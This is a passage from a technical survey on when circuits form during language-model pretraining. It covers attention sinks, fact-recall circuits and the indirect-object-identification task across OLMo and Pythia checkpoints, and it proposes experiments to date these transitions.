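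Xu calls the two checkpoints, from steps 56,000 and 126,000, "adjacent published checkpoints", but also describes the study's checkpoints as selected. AI2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) announces checkpoints for every 1,000 steps, which would put 69 others between these two.

That announcement is marked "coming soon", and AI2's edit history for the card ends in August 2024, so the note is old. AI2 may not have published all the checkpoints. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) counts 267 published checkpoints for OLMo 2 1B, but publishing one every 1,000 steps would have produced nearly 2,000. The OLMo 1B card includes a short command that lists every available checkpoint, so it is easy to check whether any are missing.

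Even one checkpoint near step 84,000, the midpoint of the interval on a logarithmic scale, would help show whether the rise was abrupt. If the share rose steadily on that scale, it would be about 39% there. A share close to 7% or 70% would mean that most of the rise happened in one half of the interval, and further checkpoints could narrow down when.

The scoring rule may make the jump look larger than it is. Xu counted a head as a sink if the first token received at least 30 times the baseline attention and no other pattern scored higher. As with previous-token heads, about 11% of a head's attention is enough to reach that threshold. A hundred heads could all start to count as sinks after going from 8% to 14%. The average attention to the first token would show how much changed.

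The change did affect most of the network. After 117 billion training tokens, OLMo had 19 sink heads, all in layers 3 to 5 (counting from 0). After 264 billion, it had 180, including 130 of the 160 heads in layers 6 to 15, where there had been none.

The start of the process is less clear. Xu places OLMo's first sink head at 10 billion tokens, but the counts show none at 52 billion. These findings conflict because the preprint also reports that no sink head ever stopped being one. Different criteria may explain the conflict. Depending on which figure is right, the first sink head formed between 2 and 10 billion tokens or between 52 and 117 billion.

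A more serious problem is that Xu's comparison of OLMo and OLMoE cannot separate the effects of data and architecture. Xu reasons that OLMoE's smoother curve must come from its architecture because, according to the preprint, both models were trained on DCLM. But AI2's card lists OLMo's training data as Dolma 1.7. Each model also has only one run, and OLMoE's curve isn't very smooth, since its share rose by 9 points over two doublings and then by 19 points in the next one.

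Xu also concludes that induction heads and sinks form in separate transitions, at training token counts that differ by a factor of 10 to 20 in OLMo and OLMoE. That factor compares the appearance of the first three induction heads with the point at which half of all heads are sinks, so it reflects how far sinks had spread more than when they began. OLMoE already had both kinds of head at its earliest public checkpoint.

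### Why sinks form, and when they should appear

The attention weights in a standard head add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy must still attend to something. Gu and colleagues argue that the sink absorbs this surplus attention. Heads copy little information from the first token, so attending to it has little effect.

The paper's experiments support this account. Replacing standard attention with a version whose weights need not add up to 1 reduced the share of sink heads from 18% to less than 1% and slightly lowered the loss. When the new version's weights were made to add up to 1, sinks returned in 30% of heads. In another experiment, every head had an extra learned key that copied nothing. This key became a sink in 73% of heads, and the sinks on the first token disappeared.

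*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) tracked a related change, in attention to the first token, throughout the training of two models. One was a standard model with the Pythia 410M architecture, and the other had gates that can scale down the output of attention. Attention to the first token rose sharply in the middle and later layers of the standard model but stayed much lower in the gated one. The surplus account predicts this difference, because a head that can reduce its output has less need for a sink.

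If the account is right, sinks should appear once heads have learned to do things that are useful only some of the time, and slower learning should delay them. Gu and colleagues found that a lower learning rate delayed sinks. But learning rate doesn't explain why sinks appeared so late in OLMo, because AI2 lists the same peak learning rate and weight decay for OLMo 1B as Gu and colleagues used. Xu counted no sink heads at step 25,000, even with a threshold that requires less attention to the first token, which should make sinks easier to find.

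*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) develops a similar idea for individual heads. One head acted as a sink on Wikipedia text but not on GitHub code, which suggests it was useful only for code. On this view, a head should become a sink only after it has specialised, so sinks might spread gradually as more heads specialise. The paper also found that, in one late layer of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, the size of the first token's residual vector grew linearly throughout pretraining.

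Another account attributes attention sinks to *massive activations*, a few components of the residual stream that become far larger than the rest. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), normalisation turns the affected tokens into nearly constant vectors, which heads can easily attend to. If so, massive activations should appear in training no later than the sinks that depend on them.

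This account could explain why Xu found no sink heads in layers 0 and 1 of any model at any checkpoint, since massive activations appear only in intermediate layers. It could also explain why the total rises quickly, because once a lower layer produces a vector with these activations, heads in many higher layers could begin to use it at about the same time. Xu's measurements don't test this account because they don't include the size of the first token's residual vector.

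However, massive activations don't seem to be necessary for sinks. Gu and colleagues' models with an extra key had sinks on that key but no massive activations. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) describes a training method that forces heads to form sinks. This method suppressed extreme activations more effectively than the other methods compared in the paper. Sinks and massive activations may usually develop together without one always causing the other.

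Some of this literature uses "formation" to mean something other than emergence during training. For example, *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) studies how sinks arise from one layer to the next in trained models. It found that changing the hidden states in one layer can alter the sinks in later layers, but this does not show when those hidden states or sinks first appear in training.

### Tests still to be done

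| Candidate | Existing evidence | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Use of learned embeddings | Zeroing them starts to hurt at about step 900 | The speed of the change, better-controlled ablations and repeated runs |
| Line-like arrangement of the embeddings | PCA at six checkpoints | A control trained on shuffled text, and a test of which heads use the line |
| Use of order with rotary or no encoding | Counts of heads with certain attention patterns in rotary models | The effect of shuffling the context at each checkpoint |
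| Attention sinks | Changes to attention that prevent, move or weaken them | Average attention to the first token at closely spaced checkpoints, with several seeds |

For learned embeddings, the most useful experiment would be to put positional embeddings from a later checkpoint into an earlier one, such as from step 6,500 into the model at step 900. If predictions that depend on order improved immediately, the heads could already use position and the embeddings had been limiting the model. A lack of improvement would be harder to interpret, because the heads might still have to develop or might need vectors in a different arrangement.

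Sinks are easier to study with existing models. Gu and colleagues found them even in the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, so the ten-seed Pythia runs could show how much the timing of sinks varies between seeds. At each checkpoint, researchers would record the average attention to the first token in every head and the size of the first token's residual vector in every layer. It would support the massive-activation account if the vector consistently grew before sinks appeared in later layers, and count against it if the sinks came first.

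OLMo has to be measured separately. The closely spaced checkpoints in AI2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B Early Training Checkpoints* end at about 78 billion tokens. If sinks spread as late in OLMo 2 as they did in OLMo 1B, most of the spread would happen after those checkpoints end.

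## Does the circuit for recalling facts appear abruptly?

To recall a fact, a language model must have stored it in its weights and have attention heads that can find it. Many facts share the same heads, so the formation of those heads could be a transition that all later fact learning depends on. Experiments with synthetic biographies support part of this idea, since the models learn almost nothing about individual people until suitable attention patterns have developed. Studies of OLMo and LMEnt, two model families trained on natural text, show that facts accumulate over time, but not how or when the shared heads form.

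### How a trained model recalls a fact

A trained model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a landmark in the city of" with "Paris". The usual account of how it does this comes largely from Geva and colleagues (2023). As Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *How do language models learn facts?*, recall works roughly as follows:

1. An early attention layer gathers the parts of the name at its last token, "Tower". The MLPs in the next layers respond to the whole name by adding what the model has stored about the tower, such as its city and its designer.
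2. Other heads carry the relation, "landmark in the city of", to the last position in the sentence.
3. In a later layer, heads at the last position attend to "Tower" and copy forward the attribute that fits the relation.

The link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris is specific to one fact, but the same attention heads could retrieve Rome for the Colosseum. A study therefore has to determine separately when the shared circuit forms and when the model learns each fact. Accuracy on a set of facts depends on both, so it could rise steadily for a long time because the model learns the facts one by one, even if the circuit formed abruptly near the start of training.

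### A plateau before the first facts

The earlier result on repetition came from Zucchet and D'Angelo's work on sparse attention. In a separate study, Zucchet and colleagues invented a population of people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, company and current city. They prepared 25 sentence templates per attribute. For each person, they used 20 of the 25 templates for each attribute in training and kept the other 5 for testing, so a model could not succeed by memorising sentences. The main model had eight layers and 44 million parameters, not counting embeddings.

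They measured the loss on the attribute values. A model that knows how common each value is, but nothing about individual people, cannot get below the entropy of the values. For a major chosen from a list of 100, that is $\ln 100$, or 4.6. Averaged over all six attributes, their lists give a baseline of about 6.8. The loss went through three phases:

1. It fell quickly to the baseline as the model learned which values were possible.
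2. It stayed there for a period almost proportional to the number of people.
3. It fell below the baseline as the model progressively learned facts about individuals.

The main experiment used five seeds. The same phases appeared with other learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes (up to 400 million parameters). They also appeared when the researchers replaced attention with a recurrent mechanism, so a plateau alone is not evidence of an attention circuit.

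In the third phase, the models also began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in their training data. The onset of these errors is a second way to date the end of the plateau, and it doesn't require choosing particular facts to test.

### Replacing the attention patterns

To find out whether attention was slowing the model's learning, Zucchet and colleagues trained a reference model and saved it at several steps. They then trained a new model from the same initial weights, replacing its attention patterns throughout training with those that one of the saved models produced on the same text. This experiment measured how easily a model could learn with given attention patterns, unlike Baherwani and colleagues' patching between checkpoints, which measured the immediate effect on a prediction.

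Patterns from later in the reference run made learning faster, and most of the improvement came from changes during the plateau. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. At those steps, the heads attended more to words that reveal the type of attribute, such as "degree", and less to the person's name.

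This is good evidence that attention was the bottleneck, but it does not identify the extraction heads, because the researchers replaced every head's pattern at once. The reference model had also trained on the same people, so its later patterns could have carried some information about individuals. That can't explain the whole effect, because patterns from the plateau, when the reference model knew almost nothing about individuals, also helped. Training the two models on different populations would rule out this explanation entirely. The experiment also needs repeating with more seeds, because only the basic loss curves come from more than one.

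Direct measurements of attention suggest that the circuit developed in parts. Heads that gather the tokens of a name appeared within a few hundred steps, perhaps because the name also helped the model predict which template came next. Attention to the person's name from the position before an attribute, a sign of extraction, rose throughout the plateau. Attention therefore changed gradually before the loss began to fall again, much as the general-purpose circuit in grokking grows before performance improves. Zucchet and colleagues note that these measurements are purely correlational.

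Another experiment shows that the circuit for recalling facts and the facts themselves can change separately. Fine-tuning a trained model on new people made it lose much of what it had learned about the original ones within a few hundred steps, but its attention patterns remained stable. A small MLP with no attention layers showed similar forgetting, which suggests that the new facts had overwritten old ones in the language model's MLPs.

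### Common names shorten the plateau

If a model can learn where to attend from a few common people and then use the same patterns for everyone else, uneven data should shorten the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by drawing person $i$ with probability

$$P(i) \propto i^{-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$, everyone appears equally often, while with $\alpha = 0.7$, the first person appears about 630 times as often as the ten-thousandth. In runs of 16,000 steps, the plateau was shortest when $\alpha$ was between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of population size. Higher values made the plateau longer again, probably because the model overfitted to a few people.

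Uneven data also slowed learning after the plateau about people who appeared rarely. The researchers therefore tried training on a small group first and then on everyone, and the model ended up with more knowledge than it did under any fixed distribution they tested. This supports the idea that the model uses the same circuit to recall facts about different people, since training on one group helped it learn about the rest.

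### When the model knows only the relation

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, give a mathematical account of a similar plateau. An *associative memory* is a matrix that stores pairs of vectors. If $e_x$ represents an input $x$ and $u_{f(x)}$ represents its answer, the matrix is

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,e_x^{\top}.$$

When the input vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, multiplying $W$ by $e_x$ gives exactly $u_{f(x)}$. If they are only nearly at right angles, the result also includes a little interference from other pairs. Nichani and colleagues prove that, with random vectors, a matrix with $d^2$ entries can store close to $d^2$ associations. They also show that a transformer can store facts in its attention heads as well as in its MLPs, so the roles these parts have in the usual account are not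 the only possible ones.

Nichani and colleagues studied learning on sequences that hid one subject and one relation among noise tokens. Each relation had its own set of possible answers. They proved that a simplified one-layer model goes through a stage in which it predicts the answer from the relation alone. At that stage, it would answer a question about the capital of France with a random capital. The model learns relations first because there are far fewer of them, so each appears more often in training.

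They then trained this model with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 possible answers per relation:

| Stage | What the model uses | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Neither the subject nor the relation, leaving 32 possible answers | $\ln 32 \approx 3.47$ |
| Plateau | The relation, leaving 8 possible answers | $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ |
| End | The subject and the relation | 0 |

These losses are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and assume that the remaining answers are equally likely.

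The proof requires at least $8R\sqrt{2D}$ subjects, where $R$ is the number of relations and $D$ is the number of answers per relation. For this experiment the minimum would be 128, so the plateau appeared well outside the range the theorem covers. An ordinary attention head also went through a relation-only stage. The theorem does not predict how long the plateau lasts or how sharply it ends.

This model has only one layer, so it cannot use separate layers to gather a name, enrich it and extract an attribute. It still stalls at a plateau where it answers from the relation alone. Such a plateau therefore shows that a model isn't using the subject, but not which part of the recall circuit is missing. The plateau is still a useful baseline for larger models, because correct answers are evidence of recall only when the relation alone could not have produced them.

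### Recall components in OLMo-7B

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether OLMo-7B, a model trained on natural text, could recall 160 facts from ten relations. The tests covered 40 checkpoints between step 5,000 (20 billion tokens) and step 200,000 (838 billion), and the end of training. Accuracy first reached 80% at about step 25,000 for facts about places and step 70,000 for facts about people, such as who directed a film.

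These results do not subtract how well a model could do by guessing from the relation alone. The group for places also includes official languages and sports, which have so few plausible answers that a model can often guess correctly. This could account for part of the group's lead.

Hakimi and colleagues traced each answer back through the network and kept the connections that contributed more than a set amount. The number of attention heads involved rose steadily during training, from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Most of the early ones contributed to many kinds of token. Heads tied to the answers for one relation increased from 8 to 78, and those tied to individual facts increased from 11 to 99. The researchers did not remove or patch any of these heads, so the heads' causal role is untested.

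The closest thing to a sudden change came around steps 35,000 to 40,000, when many of the 32 MLPs moved from a general role to one tied to the answers for a relation. But an MLP counted as general only if it contributed at more than 90% of token positions on average. One that fell from 91% to 89% would lose that role, so a small drift in several MLPs could look like a reorganisation. Plotting the percentages would help show which occurred.

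The shared machinery could also have formed before step 5,000, the first checkpoint Hakimi and colleagues tested, where 113 heads were already involved. They report that AI2 saved this run every 500 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, from the start, so there should be nine checkpoints to test between initialisation and step 5,000.

### New facts in a model that can already recall

A reported "phase shift" in recall circuits comes from a different situation. Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, taught fictional biographies to models that had already finished pretraining. At each checkpoint, they estimated how much every connection between components contributed to the answers and kept the most important ones as the circuit. They then calculated the entropy of the connections' importance,

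$$H = -\sum_e P(e)\log P(e),$$

where $P(e)$ is one connection's share of the total. A low entropy means that a few connections account for most of the importance.

The entropy fell quickly at first and then more slowly. The slowdown came at epoch 7 (an epoch is one pass through the training text) in GPT-2 Small, epoch 4 in GPT-2 Medium and epoch 1 in TinyLlama and Phi-1.5. Ou and colleagues interpret this as a shift from forming the circuit to optimising it. However, any curve that levels off must slow down somewhere, so the slowdown alone does not show that there were two phases.

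Comparing circuits gives somewhat better evidence. The researchers selected connections at the start of training, just before the turning point, just after it, and at the end, then tested each set in GPT-2 Small throughout the run. The two later sets eventually performed 54% better, on average, than the two earlier ones. The choice of connections therefore matters, but the later sets could also have performed better if the circuit had changed steadily.

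Ou and colleagues also found that heads in the middle and later layers developed the extraction function before the lower layers enriched their representations of the subjects. The biography experiments showed a similar order, with attention patterns developing before most of the facts. But the models Ou and colleagues studied could presumably recall other facts before the experiment began. Their circuits therefore show how the models learned to retrieve new facts, but we can't use them to determine when recall first appeared in pretraining.

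### Facts accumulate and fade

If shared machinery makes facts easier to learn, the same amount of exposure should have a larger effect after that machinery forms. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park et al., 2024) measured this effect after OLMo had trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. The researchers resumed training from each checkpoint and inserted passages about fictional entities at known steps. They showed the model some passages once and others ten times, either word for word or in paraphrase.

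The log-probability of the right answer rose soon after each exposure, then fell part of the way back. The average gain did not increase significantly between the earlier and later checkpoints, but it was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one. If there is a point when facts become easier to learn, the larger model had probably passed it by 170 billion tokens.

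The smaller model was much less stable at its earliest checkpoint. Chang and colleagues suggest that models may need a certain amount of pretraining before they can acquire facts stably, and that smaller models may need more. This ability may therefore emerge during pretraining, but there are too few checkpoints to tell whether the change was abrupt.

Accuracy can hide this gradual build-up because an answer counts as correct only once it ranks first. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, measured accuracy, but with much better information about what the models were exposed to during training. They trained 12 models with up to a billion parameters on English Wikipedia. They identified mentions of entities, including indirect ones such as "the team", and linked each to the training steps in which it appeared. Researchers can therefore estimate how often a subject and answer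 had appeared together before any checkpoint.

The team tested the billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps. They counted a fact as learned if the model went from a wrong answer to a right one between two tests, and as forgotten if it went the other way. The model both learned and forgot more of the frequent facts than of the rare ones. It forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared in more than 1,000 passages, and it learned 8% of those that appeared in ten or fewer.

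The model learned some facts in the first 20,000 steps and the largest share in the last 20,000. The peak varied by relation, falling between steps 80,000 and 100,000 for countries and between 60,000 and 80,000 for religions. These peaks need not reflect new circuits. The learning rate was lowest at the end, and smaller updates may have helped the model keep what it learned. Gottesman and colleagues argue that learning did not follow the learning-rate schedule, but a late peak is compatible with smaller updates improving retention.

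### One fact can have several dates

When a model appears to know a fact also depends on how researchers ask about it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, compared recall ("What is the capital of France?") with recognition ("Is Paris the capital of France?"). They fine-tuned eight pretrained models from four families on 150 synthetic facts, written only as statements. All eight models learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them.

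Two separate circuits could produce this delay, but so could one association that grows stronger. For example, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 5% and a wrong alternative 0.1% can tell them apart, but it may still fail to produce the right answer if another candidate has a probability of 20%. The training loss did not show when the gap between recognition and recall opened or closed. Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models on real events, but they had no training checkpoints for these models, so the results cannot show when either ability emerged.

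Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) studied natural pretraining more directly in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*. They tested 230 facts in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions and multiple choice, at 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, 100 of them from the main pretraining stage. They counted a fact as having emerged in a format once the average probability of the correct answer, adjusted for guessing, exceeded 0.6.

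If all formats draw on one store of facts, a known fact should be available in a new format as soon as the model can handle that format. Writing $E(f,t)$ for the checkpoint where fact $f$ emerges in format $t$, the prediction is

$$E(f,t) \le \max\left(E(f,\bar{t}),\;E(\cdot,t)\right).$$

Here $E(f,\bar{t})$ is when the fact first emerges in any other format, and $E(\cdot,t)$ is when the model becomes competent in format $t$. For example, if a model can complete "The capital of France is" by checkpoint 10 and becomes competent at multiple choice at checkpoint 15, it should choose Paris in a multiple-choice question by checkpoint 15.

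The prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 combinations that could test it, and for 50.3% in a 32-billion-parameter model. But the test for competence is lenient, because a model counts as competent once it retrieves 25% of the facts in a format. A single store whose facts differ in strength could therefore also produce many failures.

Elhelo and colleagues searched other, fully trained models for small groups of heads and MLP neurons that mattered for one fact in one format. For facts about official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing these groups reduced accuracy by 29 to 89% in the chosen format, but by no more than 8% in other formats. This suggests that some of the components are specific to a format. However, the search favored groups with this separation, so finding them does not rule out that the model also stores facts in components shared across formats.

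Under either explanation, any date given for when a model learned a fact must specify the format and the threshold. Even the shared machinery would have more than one date if the model used one set of extraction heads for completions and developed another for questions much later.

### Is there an abrupt change outside synthetic data?

None of these studies shows that the recall circuit forms abruptly in a model trained on natural text. They also provide little evidence against it, because none measured the circuit from the start of pretraining:

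| Study | Facts | When measurement began | Circuit measured during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hakimi and colleagues | Real | 20 billion tokens | Yes, without ablation or patching |
| Chang and colleagues | Fictional, added to natural text | About 170 billion tokens | No |
| Gottesman and colleagues | Real | Start of pretraining | No |
| Elhelo and colleagues | Real | During pretraining | No |
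| Ou and colleagues | Fictional | After pretraining | Yes, with estimated effects |
| Davidson and colleagues | Synthetic | After pretraining | No |

Gu and colleagues (2025) found sharp transitions in models trained on web text, but these also concerned synthetic biographies. Zucchet and colleagues speculate that similar changes occur in natural text whenever a new circuit is the main bottleneck for a task.

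Their results suggest that such a change might be easy to miss. Some names appear very often in natural text, and common names shorten the plateau. The shared heads could therefore form early, while the model is learning about a few famous people and places, and the model could then learn millions of rarer facts over the rest of training. Different relations could also leave their plateaus at different times, which would make the average improvement look smooth.

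### A test with known exposure

LMEnt is a good place to look for an early onset. It has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, about 33 million tokens apart, and a record of which entities the model had seen by then. The measure should exclude answers that the relation alone would produce. For a subject $s$, relation $r$ and correct answer $a$, one suitable score is

$$K = \log P(a \mid s,r) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(a \mid s_i,r),$$

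where $s_1$ to $s_n$ are other subjects with different answers. A model that uses only the relation would score zero. If it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.30 for the Eiffel Tower and 0.03 for each of the other landmarks, the score would be $\ln 10$, or 2.3.

The first stage needs no new training. At each checkpoint, researchers would compare facts that the model had seen about equally often, such as 20 to 40 times. If $K$ stayed near zero for these facts and then rose at one point in training, something other than exposure would have changed. Researchers would also need to control for how recently the model saw each fact, because the gains from seeing a fact fade.

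The second stage would repeat Chang and colleagues' experiment much earlier in training. Researchers would resume training from each of the first 20 checkpoints with the same learning rate and insert ten paraphrased passages about each of several fictional people. The rise in $K$ would measure how readily the model learns new facts at that point. They would test the model on each person with sentences it had not seen, and repeat the procedure with several seeds.

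If the response to new facts rose sharply, patching between a checkpoint before the rise (E) and one after it (L) could test the cause. For this, the researchers would insert one group of people before E and another between E and L, so that E had never seen the second group. They would then patch activations from L into E:

| What E receives from L | People seen before E | People seen only after E |
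|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns at the last position | $K$ rises if E had stored the facts but could not extract them | $K$ should stay near zero |
| MLP outputs at the last token of the name | $K$ rises if E could extract facts but had stored these poorly | $K$ rises if E could already extract facts |
| Both | $K$ rises if these two parts are enough for recall | $K$ rises if these two parts are enough for recall |

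If the patches failed separately but worked together, E probably lacked both parts. If the combined patch also failed, L's MLP outputs might be in a form that the rest of E could not use. Repeating the test with checkpoints closer together would reduce this problem. The researchers should also patch the same number of randomly chosen heads and MLPs, and select the important heads using facts about different people from those in the final test.

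Patching shows what E lacks at one moment, but the biography experiments suggest that attention patterns matter mainly because they help the model learn. The last stage would therefore continue training from E with L's attention patterns in place, using fictional people that neither checkpoint had seen, so that L's patterns could not supply the answers. If the model learned facts about these people as readily as L did, the later attention patterns would be enough to explain the rise.

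The rise in $K$ would count as a transition if it took less than one doubling of training. Researchers should report the timing of the rise separately for each relation and question format. If $K$ instead rose over several doublings, and the benefit of L's attention patterns grew at the same pace, the recall circuit would have formed gradually.

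## Which circuits for specific tasks have a datable onset?

The best-dated task circuit chooses the right name to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Between two neighbouring checkpoints of one Pythia model, an attention head that this circuit relies on almost completely changed where it attends. The heads that infer a task from examples strengthen gradually. Most other reported onsets fall between measurements so far apart that the change could have been abrupt or gradual.

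### A dip before the model learns the task

The name task is called *indirect object identification*. The right answer is "Mary", which appears once, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", which appears twice. In fully trained GPT-2 Small, some heads in this task's circuit move names towards the output, and others make the repeated name less likely.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed the task through training in three Pythia models. Their main measure was

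$$D = \log P(\text{Mary}) - \log P(\text{John}),$$

and they counted a prompt as correct if $D$ was positive. A model with no preference would get about half the prompts right. The 160-million-parameter model started near that level, fell to 31.7% at step 2,000 and later rose to almost 100%. At its lowest point, which Dahiya and Blondin call the *floor*, $D$ averaged −0.75, so "John" was typically about twice as likely as "Mary". The 410-million-parameter model fell to 29.3% at step 2,000, and the one-billion-parameter model to 36.3% at step 1,000.

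The smallest model's loss on ordinary text showed no sign of this, falling from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.96 at step 3,000.

The dip reflects a preference between two names that the model would rarely produce. At the dip's lowest point, the model's top prediction was neither name on almost 99% of prompts. The task's onset date therefore depends on the scoring rule. Baherwani and colleagues, who included a similar task in their patching experiments, waited until the right name ranked first, which could happen well after $D$ turns positive.

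### Copying develops before suppression

Dahiya and Blondin attribute the dip to an imbalance between two mechanisms. A model that copies names from its context has two mentions of "John" to copy but only one of "Mary", so it tends to predict "John" until it learns to suppress the repeated name.

To test the copying part, they selected heads that seemed harmful at the floor, 21 of the 144 in the smallest model. They replaced these heads' outputs at the end of new prompts with their average outputs on prompts where no name repeated. This raised $D$ by 0.80 in the smallest model, 0.29 in the middle one and 0.38 in the largest. They also built 200 control sets of other heads from the same layers, matched on properties such as how much they attended to the names. On a separate set of prompts, replacing the selected heads' outputs raised $D$ by 1.09, while doing the same for the control sets never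 raised it by more than 0.06.

This shows that the heads were harmful, but not that they copied names. To test for copying, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the information these heads read from the first "John" with information from a prompt that had another name there. The heads then promoted the other name. Dahiya and Blondin also tested whether the model gives a name an extra boost when it is repeated. With such a boost, two mentions would have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, but their combined effect was smaller.

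For the suppression part, they found the head whose removal did the most damage at the end of training and traced it back to earlier checkpoints. In the smallest model this was head 9 in layer 8 (L8·H9):

| Step | Attention to the second "John" | Direct effect on the score for "John" |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4.7% | −0.01 |
| 1,000 | 2.1% | −0.02 |
| 2,000 | 0.9% | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.34 |
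| 5,000 | 69.2% | −4.59 |
| 143,000 | 93.4% | −6.22 |

The change in attention is abrupt. It took at most 1,000 steps, or 0.6 of a doubling of training, after more than 1,000 steps with almost no change. This interval is narrower than the one for the first induction head in Pythia 1B. L8·H9's effect on its output developed more slowly, with only about a fifth of the final effect present at step 3,000. This transition should therefore be labeled as L8·H9 beginning to attend to the repeated name between steps 2,000 and 3,000, not as suppression being complete by then.

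In the 410-million-parameter model, the equivalent head's attention rose from 6% to 72% over the same interval, but its effect on the output had reached only 12% of its final value. In the one-billion-parameter model, Dahiya and Blondin measured the head only at the floor and at the end of training, so its onset is essentially undated.

### Transplanting the mature head

Baherwani and colleagues copied an attention pattern into an earlier model, but this method cannot show whether the head itself changed or only the information it receives. Dahiya and Blondin took the early model at the floor and replaced the suppressing head's query, key, value and output weights with those from the end of training. They left the rest of the model unchanged, so the transplanted head still received its information from the early model's layers.

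| Model | $D$ at the floor | $D$ with the mature head | $D$ at the end of training | Share of the improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | −0.75 | +0.85 | +3.79 | 35% |
| Pythia 410M | −0.70 | +1.88 | +3.09 | 68% |
| Pythia 1B | −0.54 | +0.98 | +3.23 | 41% |

Transplanting one head was enough to reverse the average preference in all three models, while transplanting eight randomly chosen heads recovered between −5% and 11%. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 did not reverse the preference for "John" in the two models tested, so the early head was not just a weak version of the mature one. The early layers must already have supplied enough information for a suitable head to find the repeated name.

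The suppressing head accounts for only part of the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, adding the mature weights of eight heads that promote the correct name raised the recovered share from 68% to 88%. Removing the suppressing head at the end of training left accuracy between 78% and 99%.

The transplant is strong evidence that the mature head can correct the early model, but it does not fully explain the recovery around step 3,000, because the transplanted weights came from step 143,000, when the head was far stronger. Moving the head's weights from step 3,000 into the model at step 2,000 would test whether the head's change over that interval was enough to produce the recovery. Both checkpoints are public, so this test needs no new training.

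### How well the date holds up

To time the dip more closely, Dahiya and Blondin trained another model of 160 million parameters and saved it every 50 steps around the dip. The dip reached its lowest point at step 2,850. They used a single test to measure groups of copying and suppressing heads at many checkpoints. Copying was already harmful at step 1,800, the earliest checkpoint tested, and suppression was first reliably helpful at step 6,000.

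This supports the order of the two mechanisms but does not date either one to within 50 steps. Copying could have begun at any time before step 1,800. The date for suppression is the first checkpoint where the effect was statistically distinguishable from zero, and testing more prompts might reveal the effect at an earlier checkpoint. Dahiya and Blondin also chose the suppressing heads at the end of training, so their results would miss any heads that suppressed the name early and later stopped.

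The evidence for copying is also weaker in this run, which has the best timing data. Replacing the selected heads raised $D$ by 0.319, but replacing one of the 200 control sets raised it by 0.316.

The dip recurred in nine further 160-million-parameter runs from PolyPythias, which varied the data order, the initial weights or the overall seed. Accuracy at its lowest point ranged from 15% to 36% across these runs. Replacing the second "John" with a new name raised $D$ in all nine. These tests show that the behaviour is repeatable, but they did not examine the heads.

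The table compares the evidence with the six tests for a verified transition:

| Test | Result for the name task |
|---|---|
| Change on a continuous measure | Met. $D$ reverses, and one head's attention jumps. |
| Mechanism that could prove wrong | Met. Changing the name the heads read could have had no effect, but it redirected them. |
| Ablation before and after | Partly met. The effects change over training, but there is little evidence from before the dip. |
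| Patching between checkpoints | Mostly met. The transplant works, but with weights from the end of training. |
| Changing the training setup | Partly met. The experiments changed the dip in small models, not the heads in Pythia. |
| Repetition with other seeds | Partly met. The dip recurs in nine runs, but the mechanism tests cover few runs. |

In their experiments on the training setup, Dahiya and Blondin used eight-layer GPT-2-style models and replaced 0%, 5%, 15% or 30% of the ordinary text with examples of the name task. Without examples, the models never learned the task. At 5% and 15%, accuracy dipped below chance and then recovered in all three seeds. At 30%, accuracy was above chance from the first test after training began.

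A simpler task isolated the conflict between a common rule and a rare exception. The model had to repeat the last of three symbols, except in sequences such as "a b a", where the answer was "b". In all ten runs, accuracy on the exceptions dipped below chance. The data can therefore produce a dip, but Dahiya and Blondin do not know why Pythia's data leads it to learn harmful copying first.

The learning rate may also affect the timing. In Pythia, its initial rise ends shortly before two of the three models begin to recover. Repeating the run with a longer or shorter rise would show whether the jump in L8·H9 moves with it.

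### The same task with different heads

Other models show parts of the same pattern. In two GPT-2 runs, removing the head that later became the suppressing head had almost no effect at step 1,500, but removing it at the end of training lowered $D$ by 1.9 in one run and 1.5 in the other. The head was in the same layer in both runs but had a different number, so dating the mechanism in another seed cannot rely on the same head number.

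Tigges and colleagues (2024) studied task circuits across Pythia checkpoints and reached a related conclusion. As Dahiya and Blondin summarise it, a circuit's broad algorithm and roles can remain stable during training even when different components fill those roles. The dip adds an earlier period in which the roles are wrongly balanced. The two findings are compatible but suit different labels for a transition. "The model begins suppressing repeated names" describes a role, while "L8·H9 begins attending to the repeated name" describes one component, and the two dates could differ.

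As in the name task, accuracy dipped in a factual task where two entities compete. It fell from 57% at step 512 to 8% at step 3,000, then reached 92% by the end of training. An attention head that later suppressed the wrong answer had almost no effect during the dip.

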